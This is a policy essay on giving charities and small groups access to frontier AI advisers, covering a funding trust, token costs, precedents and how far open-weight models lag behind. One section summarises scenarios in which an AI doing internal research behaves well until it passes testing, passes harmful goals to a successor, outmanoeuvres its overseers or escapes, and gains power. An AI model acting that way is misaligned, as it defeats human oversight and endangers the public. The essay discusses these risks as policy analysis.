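Eligibility is the most sensitive choice. Nardo suggests judging whether a developer has really released a model widely by asking "Can PauseAI UK use Claude 6?" PauseAI UK campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, so a developer has a reason to refuse it. A group like PauseAI UK should also be able to qualify under the trust's criteria, which should consider an applicant's type of organisation and funding, but not its opinions on AI. If more groups qualify than the trust can afford, a lottery within each category would be harder to manipulate than a panel that picks the most deserving.

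Developers would resist the rule on versions, and the trust could not make them comply without a new law. If a company refuses, the trust could still run the newest model on sale to the public. That would solve the problems of price, confidentiality and blocked work, but the developer would keep its head start. The contract should cover at least two suppliers, since a model's advice may favour the company that made it.

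It is easier to secure a model when outsiders only ask it for advice than when they test it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study supported by Google, sorts the risks of outside access into seven categories, including model theft, manipulation of the model, stolen login details and access that continues after it should have ended. It rates these risks for six types of access, from asking questions to inspecting a model's internals. The trust's users would only ask questions. For 100 small organisations, the most likely problems are probably stolen passwords and forgotten accounts, which the trust could limit with hardware security keys and accounts that expire after 90 days.

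The ombudsman needs a short deadline because a group whose question is blocked can miss its chance to be heard. If a filter stops a union from analysing a clause on biological risk ten days before a consultation closes, an answer after a month is useless. The ombudsman should also publish how often each supplier's filters block legitimate work.

### What the deployment would cost

Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top place on Epoch's capabilities index with GPT-6 Astra in October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Its list price is $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Suppose each group uses 1 billion input tokens and 100 million output tokens a month:

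1,000 × $4 + 100 × $20 = $6,000 a month

A hundred groups would cost $600,000 a month, or $7.2 million a year. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token, so the same use would cost $14.4 million a year.

This allowance is generous for people who ask the model questions. It covers 20,000 tasks a month in which the model reads 50,000 tokens (a long report) and writes 5,000. In a group with 20 staff, each person could run about 50 of these tasks per working day. Agents that run unattended for hours could use up the allowance much faster because they read the same material repeatedly. Most groups would probably stay far below the limit, but a few could exhaust it in a week.

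If the trust also employed 20 analysts at $150,000 each to help small groups check the model's answers, and spent $1.8 million on security, contracts and complaints, the total would be $12 million a year, or $120,000 per group. The trust needs the analysts because most charities have even fewer people to check a model's answers than the regulator in the earlier example.

Three months of tokens for 100 groups would cost $1.8 million, about half of the $3.64 million that Anthropic and OpenAI together reported spending on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. For a national government, $1.8 million is a small sum, but it is far more than most of the groups could raise themselves.

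### Precedents

The closest precedent for such an institution is the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress from the early 1970s until 1995. Its staff wrote long reports on technical subjects. Although its board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans from both chambers, Republicans cut off its funding after winning control of Congress in 1994. A five-year grant would protect the trust from being defunded in a single budget, though a determined legislature could still repeal the grant. The office was also slow, often taking more than a year to finish a report. An AI adviser can answer in an afternoon, but the office's reports were useful partly because experts spent time checking them.

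Governments can also pay for a model of their own. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, along with its weights, training data and methods. This openness makes it unusually easy to inspect for hidden changes, and no foreign company can withdraw it. But its largest version has 70 billion weights, while Qwen 3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but Apertus was well behind the frontier when it came out. It could summarise a consultation in many languages, but it would be a poor match for a developer's adviser in the audit talks.

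Developers already have programmes that solve parts of the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered charities discounts on ordinary subscriptions, which lower the price but don't provide early access. Commenters under Nardo's essay mention OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which let outside organisations apply for fewer restrictions on security work. One commenter could not recall an equivalent for AI research, and policy work would need its own version too. These programmes show that companies can vet organisations and adjust their filters for them.

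Small delegations at the United Nations climate talks would be natural users of an AI adviser. Many sessions run at the same time, and a delegation of four people can't attend them all. An adviser could compare each new draft with the country's position overnight and identify the session where the delegates are most needed in the morning. It could not take their place in the sessions or form the alliances that small countries rely on.

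These precedents are more useful for designing a trust than for predicting whether its advice would change any rules, which a pilot could test. If 200 groups applied and a lottery admitted 100, experts who did not know which groups had access could grade every group's submissions for a year and count how many of its proposed amendments lawmakers adopted. The pilot would have about an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.4 standard deviations in the grades. It would be less likely to detect an effect on the law, because lawmakers adopt few amendments from anyone.

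### Releasing models to everyone sooner

General release needs no criteria, trust or ombudsman. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who pointed out when GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November that people could use it for $20 a month. A neighbourhood association can afford that, but it may not get a good adviser. Understanding the client is a large part of an adviser's job, and Mowshowitz finds that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also reports mostly negative feedback from users. His assessment is a reviewer's impression, not a controlled test.

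The AI Futures essay *Beware delaying public deployment* argues for early release because of the risk that an AI system, or a small group that controls one, could seize power. This argument has little to do with advice. In the essay's simplified account, a company uses an AI internally to do AI research and help build a stronger successor, then releases the successor and repeats the cycle. Government testing just before release would come too late, because if the AI doing the research has harmful goals, it can pass them on to its successor before any outside tester sees either system.

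*AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same group, illustrates the danger. A system called Agent-4 takes over a company's AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, a superintelligence with goals its makers did not intend. By December, company and government leaders are deferring to it. The public's models are months behind, so only the company and a few senior officials see how quickly AI is advancing, and nobody acts effectively.

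The essay also explains why a test before release would probably fail to stop such a system. The AI might behave well until it passed, or outmanoeuvre the people trying to delay it. Competition would push the company to sell something so useful, and the AI could escape or a thief could steal it. Public use of earlier models, by contrast, would show society what AI can do and give outside researchers better tools and better models to study.

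This is why the essay opposes delaying releases alone. It goes further for models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, arguing that companies should release them publicly before using them for that research. One objection is that internal use helps a company learn whether a model is trustworthy. The essay accepts that this has some force, but favors using such models first in settings with less at stake than AI research.

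This rule would remove most of the developer's reason to hold a model back, since its researchers could not use the model before the public could. It would not fully close the gap in the audit talks, because it restricts internal use only for AI research, and a policy team could still consult the model before release. A rule for strategic advice would also have to cover lobbying and negotiation.

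### The risks of early release

Early release also gives criminals access to the model. The essay concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It describes the effect over one to five years as unclear, because releases teach people about the risks and allow many more defenders to prepare. It predicts that delay will do more harm than good in the long run, when safety would depend on how well society had handled AI's development as a whole.

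The essay also treats biology and hacking differently. Biological attacks probably favour the attacker more, but developers can block dangerous biology questions without hindering many defenders, whereas blocking hacking questions hinders the people who repair software. If misuse were the only concern, the safest policy might be to keep public models well behind and give defenders a long lead. The essay objects that this would be expensive, would take great discipline, and could leave society unprepared if a much stronger model suddenly came out.

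Events since then support both sides. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, created working attacks on Firefox from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It did this for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Strong models are clearly dangerous when everyone has access to them. But the model was about half a year behind the frontier in hacking, so holding back an American model would delay this kind of attack only by months.

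Competitors can also use a released model for distillation or for their own AI research, which speeds up AI development and shrinks the leader's advantage. The essay's guess is that the benefits of release outweigh these drawbacks, and it suggests blocking the use of public models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do. Blocking this use also hinders some of the safety researchers whom parity is meant to help.

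Some evidence suggests that defences against distillation work. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* said in November that Anthropic had strengthened its defences in October and that DeepSeek was reportedly struggling with tighter protections. But the United States had also restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips, and nobody has separated the effect of those restrictions from that of the defences. Several Chinese companies also deny relying on distillation.

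Some people support delaying release because they hope it will also delay development. One commenter under Nardo's essay welcomed restrictions on public access as a step towards an eventual pause, provided that safety organisations kept their access. The AI Futures essay says this could work in some circumstances, but that people with this plan should be open about it, at least to themselves. The plan could leave the public worse advised, because if the pause never comes, everyone except the developer will have lost their adviser.

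The value of policy advice supports releasing models early more strongly than it supports releasing all their abilities at once. A developer could release a model promptly with strict filters on biology and hacking, and a charity using it to interpret an audit rule would lose very little.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

A group that cannot get a developer's newest model can download an open-weight one, though it would be less capable. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 with earlier closed models on its capabilities index. The average lag was four months, and the average difference was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

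The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times with resampled test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have an outright higher score, the lag rose to six months. Epoch also thinks the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and closed companies do not always release their best models.

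Estimates of the lag in hacking skill vary. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, released in June, after measuring six to ten months for earlier models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch's estimate for GLM-5.3 in October. Hacking matters little to a union that wants advice on a bill, but the estimates suggest that a good general score can hide a longer lag in a particular skill. Nobody has published a comparable figure for strategic advice.

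*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses another general index to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Tom's Hardware is more pessimistic. It reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a different index from the same organisation, and mentions an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months.

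| Estimate | Period | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, best model overall | December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, best American model | December 2026 | General | 177 days |

The lag may matter less than whether a model is good enough for the job. According to @IT, the research firm RedMonk uses the leading Claude and ChatGPT models of November 2025 as a rough standard for useful work, and judges that open-weight models reached it between April and July 2026. Open models can also be the only ones that work for a task. When Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, came under attack in July, safeguards in closed models blocked its requests, so it used a GLM model in its defence.

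Strong open-weight models are free to download but hard to run. @IT describes Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as too large to run locally in practice. Most charities would have to rent it from a hosting company, which could see their questions unless the contract and the technology prevented it. Renting may also save little money. @IT puts the cost of Kimi K3 at about a third of Fable 5's. If that ratio applied to Fable 5's list price, the monthly allowance above would cost about $5,000, compared with $6,000 for Opus 5.5. A group that must keep everything on its own computers can use a smaller model. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year or less.

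Open weights could also become harder to get. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 under a stricter licence than Kimi K2, Meta moved from open models to a closed one, and companies now wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights. In late July the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, which led 235 companies to sign a letter against restrictions on open models. A group that relies on open models as a fallback should keep a copy of the best one it is licensed to use.

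### Whether four months matters in a year-long process

Suppose a bill on audits takes a year to pass and contains 20 loopholes from the start. The best public model can find 10 of them at the beginning of the year. As better models are released, the best one can find one more loophole every two months, so it can find 16 by the time of the vote. A group with a four-month lag could find 14 by then, as many as the best model could find in month eight.

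| Group's lag | Loopholes its model can find by the vote |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| 4 months | 14 |
| 6 months | 13 |
| 7.5 months | 12 |
| 9 months | 11 |

The 7.5-month row adds the 105-day lag from the Mythos case to the four-month lag. It is the fairest comparison with a developer's policy team, whose adviser may be more capable than any on sale.

In this example, a four-month lag means the group misses two loopholes out of 20. If it can check and explain only eight before the vote, another lawyer would help it more than a newer model. The group can also rerun the analysis whenever a better open-weight model comes out, and legislators still have most of the year to act on what it finds.

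The lag matters more in the last days before a vote, when legislators often change the text and a group has no time to wait for a better model. If the developer's allies add a clause on Monday and the vote is on Thursday, the group has to find the loophole with the model it has that week. A four-month lag would also matter much more if AI progress accelerated. At the pace of 2026, though, a well-staffed charity has enough time during the passage of an ordinary bill to make good use of a four-month-old model.
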